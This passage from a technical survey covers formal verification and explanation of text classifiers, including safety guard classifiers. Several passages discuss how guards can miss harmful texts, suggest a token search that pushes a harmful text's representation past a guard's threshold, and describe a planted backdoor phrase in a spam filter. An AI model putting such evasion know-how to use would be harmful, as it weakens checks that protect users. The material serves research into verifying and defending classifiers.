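Following a path cannot prove the label over a region, because the program computes the output only at the points where it stops. The output is constant only to a first approximation for very small steps, and over many steps the errors add up. The program can correct for this by running the classifier again, but each run checks only one more point. A path also cannot reach parts of the preimage that are not connected to its starting point. In the review network, (0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8) both have a score of 0.2, but they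 lie in different triangles, and no path of constant score connects them.

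## Which sentences a region of vectors contains

A proof over a region of vectors covers infinitely many points, but users of a classifier submit texts. The proof helps them only if the vectors of their texts fall in the region and the label that the verifier proved is correct for all of those texts. The embedding gap makes both conditions hard to check.

### The embedding gap

An embedding is a function that turns a sentence into a vector. Given a sentence, a program can easily compute its vector and check whether it lies in a box, meaning that each number in the vector falls between the box's lower and upper limits for that number. But most vectors don't come from any sentence, and no practical method lists all the sentences whose vectors lie in a given box.

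BERT's final representation of a text has 768 numbers. A computer that stores each number in 32 bits can represent about 10^7398 different vectors. There are only about 10^2296 texts within BERT's limit of 512 tokens, so at most one vector in 10^5102 can represent a text.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove a related result for decoders in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*. They study steering, in which someone with white-box access adds a fixed vector to the model's internal representations to change its behaviour. The prompts a model can receive correspond to separate points in the space of representations. For any given prompt, the distance between its point and the steered one is a smooth function of the weights, and they show that it is zero only for a vanishingly small set of weights. So, with probability 1, no prompt produces the steered representation exactly. The theorem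 does not rule out a prompt whose representation is so close to the steered one that a classifier would treat them alike.

Another part of the gap is that an embedding can place sentences with different meanings close together. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a region around "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" A language model rephrased this as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If the rephrased sentence's vector lies in the region, a verifier can prove that every point there gets the label "question about being a robot", even though that label is wrong for the rephrased sentence.

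### Cubes and boxes around real questions

Casadio and colleagues measured the gap on two tasks where missing a sentence could have legal or medical consequences. The first dataset has 6,800 variations on the question "Are you a robot?" Some laws require a chatbot to answer this truthfully, so the researchers counted the 680 ambiguous sentences as positive, which gave 3,400 positive and 3,400 negative examples. The second dataset has 1,417 medical queries and 1,500 other questions, collected from Reddit.

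A small version of BERT, trained to give similar sentences similar vectors, produced the embeddings. The classifier had the same design as the networks in safeNLP, a benchmark in the verification competition that grew out of this work. It took 30 numbers per sentence as input and correctly labelled 93.6% of the robot test questions and 94.5% of the medical ones.

The researchers then built regions around the positive training sentences in two ways. One was to draw a cube in which each of the 30 numbers may move by a fixed amount. The other was to draw a box around a sentence and its variants, as in safeNLP. For robot questions, the variants came from edits such as deleting a word or changing the tense. For medical queries, they came from Polyjuice, a language model that rewrites sentences. Before drawing any box, the program rotated the axes to fit the data, which makes the box tighter.

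Verifiability is the share of regions in which a verifier proves the label for every point. Generalisability is the share of new variants of the training sentences whose vectors fall inside at least one region. The table gives both measures for the ordinary classifier. ERAN is an incomplete verifier that works with bounds, and Marabou is a complete one.

| Regions | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou | New variants inside |
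|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions, cubes of side 0.01 | 88.67% | not reported | 1.95% |
| Robot questions, cubes of side 0.1 | 0.00% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Robot questions, boxes from word edits | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| Robot questions, one large box | 0.00% | not reported | 50.91% |
| Medical queries, cubes of side 0.01 | 97.86% | not reported | 0.09% |
| Medical queries, cubes of side 0.1 | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
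| Medical queries, boxes from rewrites | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |
| Medical queries, one large box | 0.00% | not reported | 37.13% |

The smallest cubes are the easiest to verify, so they look best if judged only by the share of successful proofs, but they contain almost none of the new variants. The 3,400 cubes around robot questions held 2,821 of 144,500 new variants, fewer than one per cube. The 989 cubes around medical queries held 10 of 11,209.

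Boxes built from variants do better on both measures than cubes of side 0.1. On the robot questions, the two kinds of region have almost the same average volume, so the difference comes from their shape. A region's volume is also a poor guide to what it contains. The word-edit boxes together fill less than 10^-22 of the volume of the box around all the training sentences, yet they contain nearly half of the new variants.

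The 47.67% figure counts all the word-edit boxes, although even Marabou could verify only 11.69% of them. For the robot questions, the "new variants" were training sentences with typing errors or changed words, produced by the same kinds of edit as the boxes. It is unknown how many questions worded independently of the training sentences, such as "Am I speaking with a person?", fall inside the boxes.

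### Training the classifier on the boxes

Casadio and colleagues used adversarial training to increase the share of boxes that Marabou could verify. At each training step, a program searches the box around a sentence for the point where the classifier does worst, then trains the classifier to label that point correctly. The verified share rose from 11.69% to 45.12% for word-edit boxes on the robot questions, and from 61.57% to 82.24% for rewrite boxes on the medical queries. Test accuracy fell by about one percentage point on each task.

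Adding the variants to the training data as ordinary examples lowered the share of verified rewrite boxes to 38.22% and barely changed the share of verified word-edit boxes, which was 11.30%. This may be because a box is verified only if the classifier gives the right label at every point in it, including the empty space between the variants, while the added examples constrain the classifier at only a few points.

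It is less clear how much the boxes' link to language helped. Adversarial training on plain cubes of side 0.1 brought verifiability on the word-edit boxes to 41.93%, close to the best result. On the medical rewrite boxes it reached only 66.22%, compared with 82.24% from training on the rewrite boxes themselves. No kind of training helped with very large regions, and verifiability stayed at zero for the single box around all positive sentences.

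The results also depend heavily on the verifier. On the same adversarially trained medical classifier and the same rewrite boxes, CORA proved 29.10% of the boxes, ERAN 57.36%, Marabou 82.24% and α,β-CROWN 88.41%, so most of CORA's failures were false alarms.

Larger embedding models made verification harder. With the small BERT model, Marabou verified more than 70% of the boxes for adversarially trained medical classifiers. With two GPT-based models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, it verified 20% and 25%. The boxes for these models were more than 50 orders of magnitude larger in volume than those for the small BERT model.

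### Wrong sentences in verified boxes

A box built from variants is a sound specification only if every variant keeps the label of the original sentence. Two people checked 290 pairs for Casadio and colleagues. For robot questions rephrased by the chatbot Vicuna, one judged the label wrong in 20% of cases and the other in 24%. For typing errors and word edits, both shares were below 5%. They often disagreed about which sentences had changed their label, so these are rough estimates. Some of the medical rewrites were plainly odd, such as one in which Vicuna rephrased a question about a missed period as if the user had mislaid an object.

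Casadio and colleagues therefore propose a third measure, embedding error, the share of regions that contain at least one sentence of the wrong class. To estimate it, they produced 40,270 variants of negative sentences from the robot dataset and 12,709 from the medical one, and checked whether any fell inside a verified box for the positive class.

In the worst case, 3 of the 3,400 boxes around robot questions contained such a sentence, an embedding error of 0.09%. This count seems to include only verified boxes, because it changes with the classifier even when the boxes stay the same. Marabou verified about 744 boxes in that experiment, so the error among verified boxes would be about 0.4%. For medical queries, the embedding error was zero.

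One of the wrong sentences in the box was "You a chump", a variant of the negative example "Are you a chump?" In other cases the problem was the dataset's labels. "are robot you you a" is labelled negative because it is ungrammatical, but a program that reorders words can turn a real robot question into something very similar. An embedding error of zero means only that none of the wrong sentences the researchers tried were in the box. Proving that the box contains no wrong sentences at all would require the inverse of the embedding.

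The same experiment measured the share of variants of positive sentences that fell into verified boxes. For the best classifier on each task, this share was 21.65% for robot questions and 70.6% for medical queries, almost the same as the share of boxes verified, 21.89% and 73.47%. The researchers appear to have built the boxes from the same variants they counted. If so, each verified box was certain to contain its own variants, and the figures add little evidence about new sentences.

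These two results came after a filter had removed variants whose vectors pointed in a very different direction from the original's. On the robot questions, the filter raised verifiability from 15.92% to 21.89%, but the number of boxes with a wrong sentence rose from one to three. The filter measures similarity using the embedding, so it cannot catch sentences that the embedding wrongly places together.

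How much an embedding error matters depends on how the classifier is used. Casadio and colleagues suggest putting the verified classifier in front of a chatbot, so that fixed rules handle questions about its identity or about medicine. If a sentence that doesn't belong falls in a verified box, the chatbot discloses that it is a machine when nobody asked, which is only a nuisance. If someone instead verified boxes of "safe" sentences, a dangerous sentence in such a box would be let through, with a formal proof that the classifier labels it safe.

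### Verifying the head of a guard classifier

Kezins and colleagues moved the boxes to the last layer of the classifier. They ran their 10,000 toxic texts from the Toxigen dataset through the guards built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B and drew a box around the final representations. Only the head σ(w·h + b) and the threshold τ come after this layer.

The worst point in the box then has an exact formula. If number i of the representation lies between l_i and u_i, the lowest possible value before the sigmoid is

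z_min = Σ_i min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b

For a positive weight, the worst choice is the lower end of the range, and for a negative weight it is the upper end. The numbers in a box can vary independently, so the worst choices combine into a single corner. Finding it takes one pass over the weights. The bounds don't loosen as they do in bound propagation, because there is no chain of layers. If σ(z_min) is above τ, the answer is UNSAT, meaning that no vector in the box escapes the guard. Otherwise it is SAT.

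Every test returned SAT for all three guards, both with single boxes and with sets of smaller boxes around clusters of texts. The result was the same at the best-balanced thresholds and at the lower ones that had flagged every harmful text in the small test set. Kezins and colleagues conclude that all three guards have "safety holes" that testing by simulated attack had not ruled out.

### The empty corner

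An example with two-number representations shows why this conclusion needs care. Let w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5, with a score threshold of 0.5, and suppose the known harmful texts have the representations (0, 0) and (1, 2). Both give 0.5 before the sigmoid and a score of 0.62 after it, so the guard flags both. In the smallest box around them, the first number ranges from 0 to 1 and the second from 0 to 2. The formula gives the corner (0, 2), where the value before the sigmoid is 2·0 − 2 + 0.5 = −1.5 and the score is 0.18. The verifier therefore returns SAT, though perhaps no text has a representation near that corner.

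Rotating the axes would remove the problem here. With one axis through the two points, the box shrinks to the line between them, where every point scores 0.62, and the answer becomes UNSAT. Kezins and colleagues did rotate their boxes, but when each vector has 768 numbers, a rotation cannot remove all the empty corners. Such a box has 2^768 corners, or about 10^231, and was built from only 10,000 texts.

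The worst corner is also far more extreme than any likely text. Suppose that each of the 768 products w_i h_i varies independently between −0.1 and 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and that b is 5. Their sum then has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so a typical harmful text scores above 0.9 and only about one in several thousand scores below a threshold of 0.5. At the worst corner, all 768 products equal −0.1, and the value before the sigmoid is 5 − 76.8 = −71.8. The test therefore returns SAT even though this guard is very good.

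A perfect guard could also fail the test if harmless texts share the box. Kezins and colleagues built trial boxes from 9,900 harmful texts and checked them on 100 other harmful texts and 100 harmless ones. The single box for GPT-2 had a precision of 56%, so it contained many of the harmless texts. A guard that labelled those texts correctly would score them below the threshold, so the answer would have to be SAT. An UNSAT answer would have proved that the guard raises false alarms on them.

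### Can anyone recover the prompt?

Kezins and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot produce a text for any of their counterexamples. They call it "fundamentally impossible" to turn the single vector at the end of the network back into a sequence of tokens. Instead, they ran the guards on the known harmful texts from which they had built the boxes. Some scored far below the thresholds, with lowest scores of 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama. They take this as confirmation that the SAT results are more than artefacts of the boxes' shape.

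For the single boxes, the reply is correct but makes the boxes unnecessary. Each box contains every text used to build it, so one text scoring below the threshold guarantees the answer SAT. Running the guard on the 10,000 texts finds the same errors and identifies the misclassified texts. The reply is weaker for the smaller boxes because the clustering method leaves out texts that belong to no cluster, and Kezins and colleagues do not report whether it left out the low-scoring ones.

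Some of the low scores may not be errors either. In one published example, the prompt is a list of sexist remarks and the model answers with an unrelated comment about newspaper articles. Whether a guard should flag this exchange depends on whether the specification applies to the prompt or the answer.

The claim of impossibility is too strong for vectors that come from a text. Mishra and colleagues report an earlier theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues that two different prompts almost surely never give a decoder the same internal representation. Nikolaou and colleagues also give an algorithm, SipIt, that recovers the exact prompt from a decoder's representations. Mishra and colleagues applied SipIt to steered representations in three language models and found no matching prompt, as their own theorem predicts. These results are about decoders, so they apply more directly to GPT-2 and Llama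 than to BERT.

The corner of a box is an artificial point, like a steered representation, and most likely no text produces it exactly. But an attacker only needs a harmful text whose representation lies on the wrong side of the threshold, which is a large region around the corner. A search that changes the tokens of a harmful text to push its representation towards the corner could show whether real texts reach that region. If it succeeded, it would replace an abstract counterexample with a misclassified text that anyone can check.

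An UNSAT answer would prove more about real texts than a SAT answer does. Every text whose representation falls in the box would get the label "harmful", including texts not yet written. The guarantee holds for the complete classifier, even though the proof covers only the head, because the rest of the network produces the representation. But checking whether a text's representation falls in the box requires running the network on the text, which also gives the label. The proof becomes useful when there is separate evidence that the representations of future harmful texts will fall in the box.

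For the guard built on Llama, such evidence is lacking. Its single box contained only 23 of the 100 held-out harmful texts, against 83% for GPT-2, and splitting it into smaller boxes raised the share to at most 28%. Kezins and colleagues explain this by the way the larger model spreads its representations of harm over a wide area. The number of dimensions may explain much of it. For any single number, a new text has a chance of 2 in 9,901 of falling outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones. Llama's representation has 4,096 numbers, and if they varied independently, a new text would stay within all the ranges with a probability of

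(1 − 2/9,901)^4,096 ≈ 44%

With 768 numbers, the same calculation gives 86%, close to the result for GPT-2. The actual numbers are not independent, and the program fitted the axes to the same 9,900 texts, which can lower the share further.

### Probabilities instead of boxes

Kezins and colleagues also tried a specification without corners, a Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions) fitted to the representations of the 10,000 harmful texts. The head is linear before the sigmoid, so it turns a bell curve with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ into a one-dimensional bell curve with mean w·μ + b and variance wᵀΣw. This makes it possible to calculate the share of the modelled distribution that lies above the threshold. The table compares this share with the same guards' recall on 100 harmful test texts.

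| Guard | Modelled share above the best-balanced threshold | Measured recall at that threshold | Modelled share above the lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85% | 98% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 100% | 80% |

For Llama, the two thresholds are the same. For BERT, the jump from 55% to 100% occurs because almost half of the modelled texts score just below the best-balanced threshold of 0.48, but hardly any score below the lower threshold of 0.13. BERT's mixture had only one bell curve, and the two shares together imply that the centre of that curve corresponds to a score between 0.48 and 0.50.

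The calculation is exact for the fitted distribution, but that distribution is only a model of the texts. For BERT and Llama, the modelled share is 20 to 31 percentage points below the measured recall, perhaps because the 100 test texts are unrepresentative or the bell curves fit badly. The fit is especially doubtful for Llama, because the researchers had to ignore all correlations between its 4,096 numbers. For example, if two numbers always rise together and have weights of 1 and −1, their effects cancel, but a model without correlations adds their variances. Counting how many of the 10,000 harmful texts each guard flags would give the share without any assumption about the shape of the distribution.

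## Describing regions by rules about words

A rule about words describes a region that people can recognise. They can see whether a text begins with "not", but they need a program to check whether its vector lies in a certain box. The hard part is finding rules that hold for every text they cover and that cover more than a few texts.

### Sufficient reasons

A sufficient reason for a label is a set of words in the text that is enough to determine the label. If these words stay in place, the classifier gives the same label whatever words fill the other positions. A sufficient reason therefore describes an input region consisting of all texts with these words in these positions.

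The toy classifier with 64 inputs outputs "positive" if an input contains "good" but not "not", so it labels "not good film" negative. The first word alone is a sufficient reason, because every input that begins with "not" is negative. The rule "the first word is 'not'" covers 16 inputs, since the other two positions can each hold any of four words. "Good film film" is positive, and its only sufficient reason consists of all three words, because changing "good" to "bad", or either "film" to "not", makes the input negative. The resulting rule covers only this input.

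The same is true of all 19 positive inputs, because putting "not" in any position would change their label. Describing the preimage of "positive" therefore takes 19 rules. The single rule "'good' occurs and 'not' does not" would also describe it, but a sufficient reason can only require words, not forbid them. The 45 negative inputs take 11 rules. Three of these, one for "not" in each position, cover 37 inputs, and the other eight inputs need a rule each.

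A sufficient reason explains the classifier's label but does not show whether that label is right. For example, the rule for inputs that begin with "not" also covers "not bad film", which the classifier gets wrong.

### The cost of an exact reason

Checking a sufficient reason is a verification problem. With two free positions, BERT's vocabulary gives 932 million versions of the text. Labeling them all at 10 milliseconds each would take about 108 days, so larger regions need a proof instead of labeling every version.

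Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) report in *Local vs. Global Interpretability* that, for ReLU networks with yes-or-no inputs, checking whether a given set of inputs is a sufficient reason is coNP-complete. So even when a set is a sufficient reason, there may be no short proof that it is.

Finding the smallest reason is harder still. Checking whether a given set of words is a reason is already coNP-complete, and a 20-word text has 21,699 sets of one to five words to choose from. Having to both choose and check a set puts the problem at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which most computer scientists believe is strictly larger than both NP and coNP.

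A program can stop at a reason from which it can't drop any more words. It starts with the whole text as the reason and tries to drop one word at a time, which takes 100 checks for a text of 100 words. The result depends on the order. In "not not film", the program ends up with whichever "not" it tries to drop last. Some texts have a huge number of such reasons. If a classifier outputs "positive" whenever at least 10 of a text's 20 words are favourable, and all 20 are, then any 10 of them form such a reason, and there are 184,756 ways to choose them.

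*Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) proves that, for n inputs, even guaranteeing a reason at most nearly √n times as long as the smallest is hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. A heuristic may still find short reasons for many texts.

### Why global reasons can be easier

A local reason explains the label of one text, while a global sufficient reason is a set of positions whose words determine the label of every text. If a classifier uses only the first ten words of a text, those ten positions are a global sufficient reason.

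Although this seems a much stronger requirement, Bassan, Amir and Katz prove that finding the smallest global reason for a ReLU network is only coNP-complete. This is because there is exactly one global reason from which no position can be dropped.

Two different minimal global reasons cannot exist, because the overlap of two global reasons is always a global reason too. Suppose, for example, that positions 1 and 2 determine the label, and that positions 2 and 3 also determine it. Take any two texts, x and z, with the same word in position 2, and build a third text from the first two words of x and the remaining words of z. The third text has the label of x because it matches x in positions 1 and 2, and it has the label of z because it matches z in positions 2 and 3. So x and z have the same label, and position 2 alone is a global reason.

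A program can therefore test the positions one by one, in any order. A position belongs to the minimal global reason if and only if changing the word there changes the label of at least one text. For 512 positions, the program must solve 512 hard verification problems, but it doesn't have to search through sets of positions.

For linear classifiers, by contrast, finding a global reason is coNP-complete, although finding a local one takes polynomial time. Each word adds a fixed amount to the score, so a program can find a local reason by ranking the words of one text and keeping the most influential until the others can't change the label. To find a global reason, it must determine whether a word can ever affect the label. Suppose the weights are whole numbers, the score must reach 100, and one word has a weight of 1. That word affects the label only if some of the other weights add up to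 exactly 99, and deciding whether they do is the subset-sum problem.

The global reason is also less informative, because it lists the positions that matter but not which texts get which label. For the toy classifier, it contains all three positions. In a BERT sentiment classifier, almost any position can hold a word that reverses a review's sentiment, so the global reason would probably contain almost every position.

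### Guarantees over a dataset

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) relaxes the definition so that smaller sets of positions can qualify. A set of positions is a global reason at level δ if a randomly drawn text and a second text, drawn at random from those with the same words in those positions, get the same label with a probability of at least δ.

If all 64 inputs of the toy classifier are equally likely, this probability is 58% with no position fixed, 66% with one, 79% with two and 100% with all three. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that fixing another position never lowers the probability, for any classifier and any distribution of texts.

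For a single text, fixing a word can make the label less certain. The toy classifier labels 45 of the 64 inputs (70.3%) negative, including "bad film film". Of the 16 inputs that begin with "bad", it labels only 11 (68.8%) negative. Fixing "bad" excludes the inputs that begin with "not", all of which it labels negative.

This difference can make local reasons harder to find. A program looking for a global reason can drop positions one at a time and stop when every further removal would bring the probability below δ. Since dropping more positions never raises the probability, no smaller set of the remaining positions can qualify. With a local reason, dropping two words together might succeed even if dropping either one alone fails, so the program may have to try many combinations.

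If the distribution is a fixed dataset, the program can calculate the global probability by counting. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that it can then find a minimal global reason in polynomial time for any classifier that runs in polynomial time. For the local version, they prove that no polynomial-time method works for all neural networks unless P equals NP. But the minimal global reason is no longer unique. For example, at a level of 75%, any two of the toy classifier's three positions form one.

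A guarantee over a dataset covers only that dataset, and for text it can be uninformative. Suppose that in a set of 10,000 reviews, no two have the same words at all of a dozen chosen positions. Each review then matches only itself at those positions, so matching reviews always have the same label. The dozen positions therefore form a perfect global reason, no matter what the classifier has learned.

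### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduces a method that uses sampling instead of proof and needs only black-box access to the model. It looks for a few words in a text that, with high probability, keep the label the same when other words change. In a user study, people who saw these rules predicted a model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely and with less effort than people who saw linear explanations or none.

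In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) analyse how the standard program handles text. The program keeps the words of a candidate rule and gives each remaining word a 50% chance of being replaced by a placeholder for an unknown word. The rule's precision is the share of the resulting texts that keep the label, and the program requires at least 95%. Its coverage is the share of texts in a collection that contain the rule's words. Because coverage can take a lot of computation, the default program looks for the shortest rule instead of the one with the greatest coverage.

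In one example, the program explains why a classifier labels a restaurant review positive. The rule is that the review contains the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", and it has a precision of 97% and a coverage of 12%. The coverage is the share of other people's reviews that contain all four words. The precision is calculated from altered copies of the one review, so it doesn't measure how often the classifier labels those other reviews positive. A negative review can also fit the rule, such as "Not even the great view could save a bad meal and a fine for parking".

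In the toy classifier's case, replacing words of "good film film" with placeholders never introduces "not", so the rule "'good' occurs" has a precision of 100% on these samples. But the classifier labels only 19 (51%) of the 37 inputs that contain "good" as positive. The program can instead use BERT to suggest replacement words, which gives more natural texts, but the sample still depends on which words BERT assigns high probability.

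Sampling can also lead to a rule that omits a word the classifier's output depends on. For example, a classifier might output "positive" only if both "great" and "food" occur, and a review might contain "great" five times and "food" once. The rule "food" alone has a precision of 97%, because the program removes all five occurrences of "great" in only one of 32 copies. This passes the test, so the shortest rule leaves out "great". Lopardo and colleagues prove that such omissions can happen when a word is frequent in the text. They also prove that if a version of Anchors searches all possible rules, the rule it chooses never includes a word that has no effect on the classifier's output. Their proofs cover classifiers that use weighted word counts, which are much simpler than BERT.

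### Training a classifier to give its reason

Sufficient subset training, the method of Bassan, Eliav and Gur, avoids a search after training by making the model select a reason along with the label. Besides the label, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each token, and the tokens with at least 0.5 form the reason. During training, the program keeps these tokens, changes the others and runs the network again. Training then minimises

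L_pred + λ · L_faith + ξ · L_card

The first term penalises wrong labels, the second penalises a different label on the second run, and the third penalises long reasons. The factors λ and ξ set the balance between them.

The researchers trained BERT models in this way on film reviews from IMDB and on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the model must decide how one sentence relates to the other. In one version, the program replaced the remaining tokens with BERT's mask token, and in the other it replaced them with random tokens. The table compares the results with Anchors and with SIS, another method that searches for a reason after training. The last two columns give the share of test texts that kept their label when the program changed everything outside the reason.

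| Task and method | Time per text | Share of the text in the reason | Label kept with masks | Label kept with random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, Anchors | 22.4 s | 1.1% | 39.6% | 89.1% |
| IMDB, SIS | 14.9 s | 22.6% | 97.9% | 89.0% |
| IMDB, trained with masks | about 0.001 s | 29.0% | 98.1% | not reported |
| IMDB, trained with random tokens | about 0.001 s | 49.7% | not reported | 95.7% |
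| SNLI, Anchors | 94.8 s | 10.0% | 40.2% | 35.2% |
| SNLI, SIS | 23.1 s | 12.7% | 49.3% | 44.8% |
| SNLI, trained with masks | about 0.001 s | 39.0% | 95.9% | not reported |
| SNLI, trained with random tokens | about 0.001 s | 53.7% | not reported | 95.4% |

Training makes the reasons thousands of times faster to obtain and, on SNLI, far more reliable. Anchors also failed to finish within ten minutes on 20% of the IMDB reviews. However, the training produces a somewhat different classifier, which loses less than one percentage point of accuracy on either task and takes about twice as much computation to train. Like the readable heads that Su and colleagues attached to their models, the reasons can explain only the new classifier, not an existing one.

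The scores support narrower claims than the term "sufficient reason" suggests. With masks, each test compares the original text with a single altered version. A score of 98.1% means that the altered version kept the original label for 98.1% of the reviews. It doesn't measure what happens when other words replace the masks. Random tokens test more of the region, but most of the resulting texts are gibberish.

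The reasons are also long. If a reason fixes 100 tokens of a 200-token review, the region still contains an enormous number of sequences, but perhaps only one that anyone has written, because hardly any other real review will have the same tokens in the same places.

It's also unclear how much the training with random tokens taught the model to choose which tokens belong in a reason. In an experiment with images of digits, the reasons settled at 50% of the input when the penalty for length was close to zero. Bassan, Eliav and Gur attribute this to the network's random starting values, which select an arbitrary half. The reasons for text are close to that length, at 49.7% and 53.7% of the tokens. The researchers say they are this long because it is difficult to keep the label the same when the other tokens are random. This is plausible, but settling the question would require a comparison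 with randomly chosen halves.

### Extracting a decision tree

A decision tree describes the whole classifier, or at least its behaviour on a chosen set of texts. It consists of yes-or-no questions, and each path from the first question to a label is a rule. Ordinary methods for extracting a tree from a neural network don't guarantee how closely the tree matches the network. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) add such a guarantee in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* and use it to study gender bias.

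The researchers tested two sizes of BERT and two of RoBERTa on filling in a blank, the task these models learn in pre-training. Each sentence gave a person's period of birth, place of birth and occupation, with a blank for the pronoun. Five periods, nine places and eight occupations gave 360 sentences. The models nearly always preferred "he" or "she", so the researchers could treat them as two-label classifiers.

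The guarantee is of a kind called probably approximately correct, or PAC. "Approximately" means that the tree and the model disagree on at most a share ε of the sentences, weighted by how often they occur. "Probably" means that this holds with a probability of at least 1 − δ over the random choice of training sentences. If the tree disagrees with the model on at most k training sentences, the guarantee requires a sample of at least

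m = (1/ε) · [ln(|H| · (k + 1) · ε^(1−k) / δ) + k] + k

where |H| is the number of trees under consideration. The study set ε to 0.2 and δ to 0.1, so a tree should match the model on at least 80% of sentences, with 90% confidence. The required samples ranged from 124 sentences, for trees with three questions and no disagreements, to 546 for trees with 18 questions and up to 15 disagreements.

Six of the study's 16 sample sizes are larger than the set of 360 sentences, which is possible because the program draws with replacement. Running the model once on each sentence would take fewer queries than those samples and give a complete answer. The template is useful as a test because the tree can be checked against every sentence. The results below show how well trees with ten questions, built from 409 draws, matched the models, averaged over ten runs.

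| Model | Sentences with a different label, of 360 | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 20.2 | 94.4% |
| RoBERTa-large | 9.8 | 97.3% |
| BERT-base | 14.5 | 96.0% |
| BERT-large | 3.2 | 99.1% |

Fidelity, the share of sentences on which the tree and the model agree, was far above the guaranteed 80%, because the guarantee has to allow for the worst case. The trees relied mainly on occupation, followed by birth period and place. "If nurse, then female" made up half of the common rules that Ozaki and colleagues list, and the rules for industrialists, footballers and boxers all led to "male". These findings agree with an earlier study that used the same sentences but extracted rules differently.

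The tree is readable because the researchers chose 22 features in advance. Recording which words occur in free text would take thousands of features, and a small tree might not match BERT well.

### Inferring what a label means

Someone who comes across an undocumented classifier may not know what its labels mean. In *Label Forensics*, Du, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to find out by generating sentences and observing how the classifier labels them, without access to its weights or probabilities.

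Their method works as follows:

1. A language model writes sentences around words from WordNet, a database that organises English words by meaning. The program groups the sentences by the label that the classifier gives them. If a label gets too few, it adds paraphrases, sentences with related words and harmful texts from an existing collection.
2. A second model turns each sentence into vectors, adds random noise and converts the result back into a new sentence. The program looks for the largest amount of noise at which at least 70%, for instance, of the new sentences keep the label.
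3. For each label, the program selects sentences that tolerate a lot of noise, lie close to the average of their own label and lie far from the averages of the others.
4. A language model suggests short descriptions of the selected sentences, and another model checks how many of the sentences imply each description.

The selected sentences and their noise levels describe a region from which anyone can draw examples. Du and colleagues drew 100 sentences for each label of five classifiers. On average, 91.1% kept the expected label for emotions, 86.6% for sentiment, 96.0% for spam, 95.5% for toxicity and 92.0% for jailbreak prompts, which try to make a model ignore its safety rules.

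The short descriptions were much less reliable. For the emotion classifier they nearly matched the real labels, with "joy, cheerfulness" for joy. But the method described spam as "irrationality, trustlessness" and jailbreak prompts as "fulfillment, prerequisites". It would be hard to guess from the last pair what the classifier detects, even though the classifier assigned that label to 84% of the sentences drawn for it.

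High consistency can also be easy to achieve. All 100 sentences drawn for the label "clean prompt" received it, but the jailbreak classifier probably gives that label to almost any ordinary sentence. A comparison with sentences drawn without the method would show how much the method contributes. The scores also don't measure what share of all texts with a given label fall within the region.

Du and colleagues then applied the method to an undocumented classifier on Hugging Face with two labels. Sentences with label 0 were mostly critical, such as one about a company's nasty policy, and those with label 1 were mostly favourable. The researchers concluded that the classifier detects sentiment. The examples make this plausible, but nobody can confirm it without documentation. The numerical check is also weak, because label 0 was only slightly more similar to "very negative" in a known sentiment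 classifier (0.36) than to "not spam" in a spam filter (0.31).

### What high fidelity can hide

A tree or rule that agrees with the classifier on nearly all texts may still miss the region one is looking for. Suppose a spam filter labels 99% of messages correctly, and a rule extracted from it labels every message correctly. The rule has a fidelity of 99%, but the 1% of messages on which it differs from the filter contains all of the filter's errors, so the rule describes none of them.

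The guarantee in the gender study has the same weakness. Each occupation appears in 45 of the 360 sentences, or 12.5%. If all sentences are equally likely, a tree could disagree with the model on every sentence about nurses and still stay within the permitted 20%. The tree would then not show the clearest bias that Ozaki and colleagues found. The real trees disagreed with the models much less often, but the 20 disagreements for RoBERTa-base could still include half of the 40 sentences about one continent.

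A stricter guarantee needs more queries. For a tree with ten questions and no disagreements in the sample, the formula gives about 46,000 queries for ε = 0.001. At 10 milliseconds each, these take less than eight minutes. The larger obstacle is finding a small tree that agrees with a BERT classifier on all 46,000 texts. Even then, the tree could disagree with the classifier on every text in a region that contains fewer than one in a thousand texts.

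Rare regions are a particular problem if someone has planted them, for example by making a spam filter let through any message that contains a certain odd phrase. Label Forensics would almost certainly never generate the phrase, and a tree would not test for it. A sufficient reason with a proof would be more useful, because the proof also covers texts that contain the phrase. For a message that the filter labels "spam", any reason that leaves enough room for the phrase would fail the check, and the counterexample might reveal the phrase.

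Sampling inside each rule's region can reveal some of what an overall average hides. Ozaki and colleagues suggest drawing sentences that satisfy the conditions along a path of the tree, as the older extraction method Trepan does. A rule for nurses would then be tested on many sentences about nurses, even if such sentences are rare overall. This changes the distribution of the training sentences, so the guarantee would need a new analysis. The method would also test only regions that the tree's features can describe. The 22 features cover period, place and occupation, so no path can single out retired nurses.

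## Finding groups of errors in labelled data

An extracted rule doesn't show which of a classifier's labels are wrong. For that, one also needs the right labels, which for text usually come from people who have labelled examples by hand. Slice discovery starts from such examples. A program receives labelled texts together with the classifier's outputs and looks for slices, which are describable groups of texts with an unusually high error rate. Menon and Srivastava (2024), in *DISCERN*, write the condition for a group c as

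P(f(x) ≠ y | x in c) > P(f(x) ≠ y)

where y is the annotators' label. Both probabilities are error rates on validation data, meaning labelled texts that the developers kept out of training.

Slice discovery needs no mathematical theory of the network, so attention and softmax don't make it harder. But it can find errors only among the texts in the dataset, while a proof covers every text in a region. If a slice makes up one in a thousand texts, a dataset of 10,000 contains only about ten examples of it. Slice discovery also treats the annotators' labels as correct, so it can't distinguish a group of mislabelled texts from a group of classifier errors.

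### Slices from known properties

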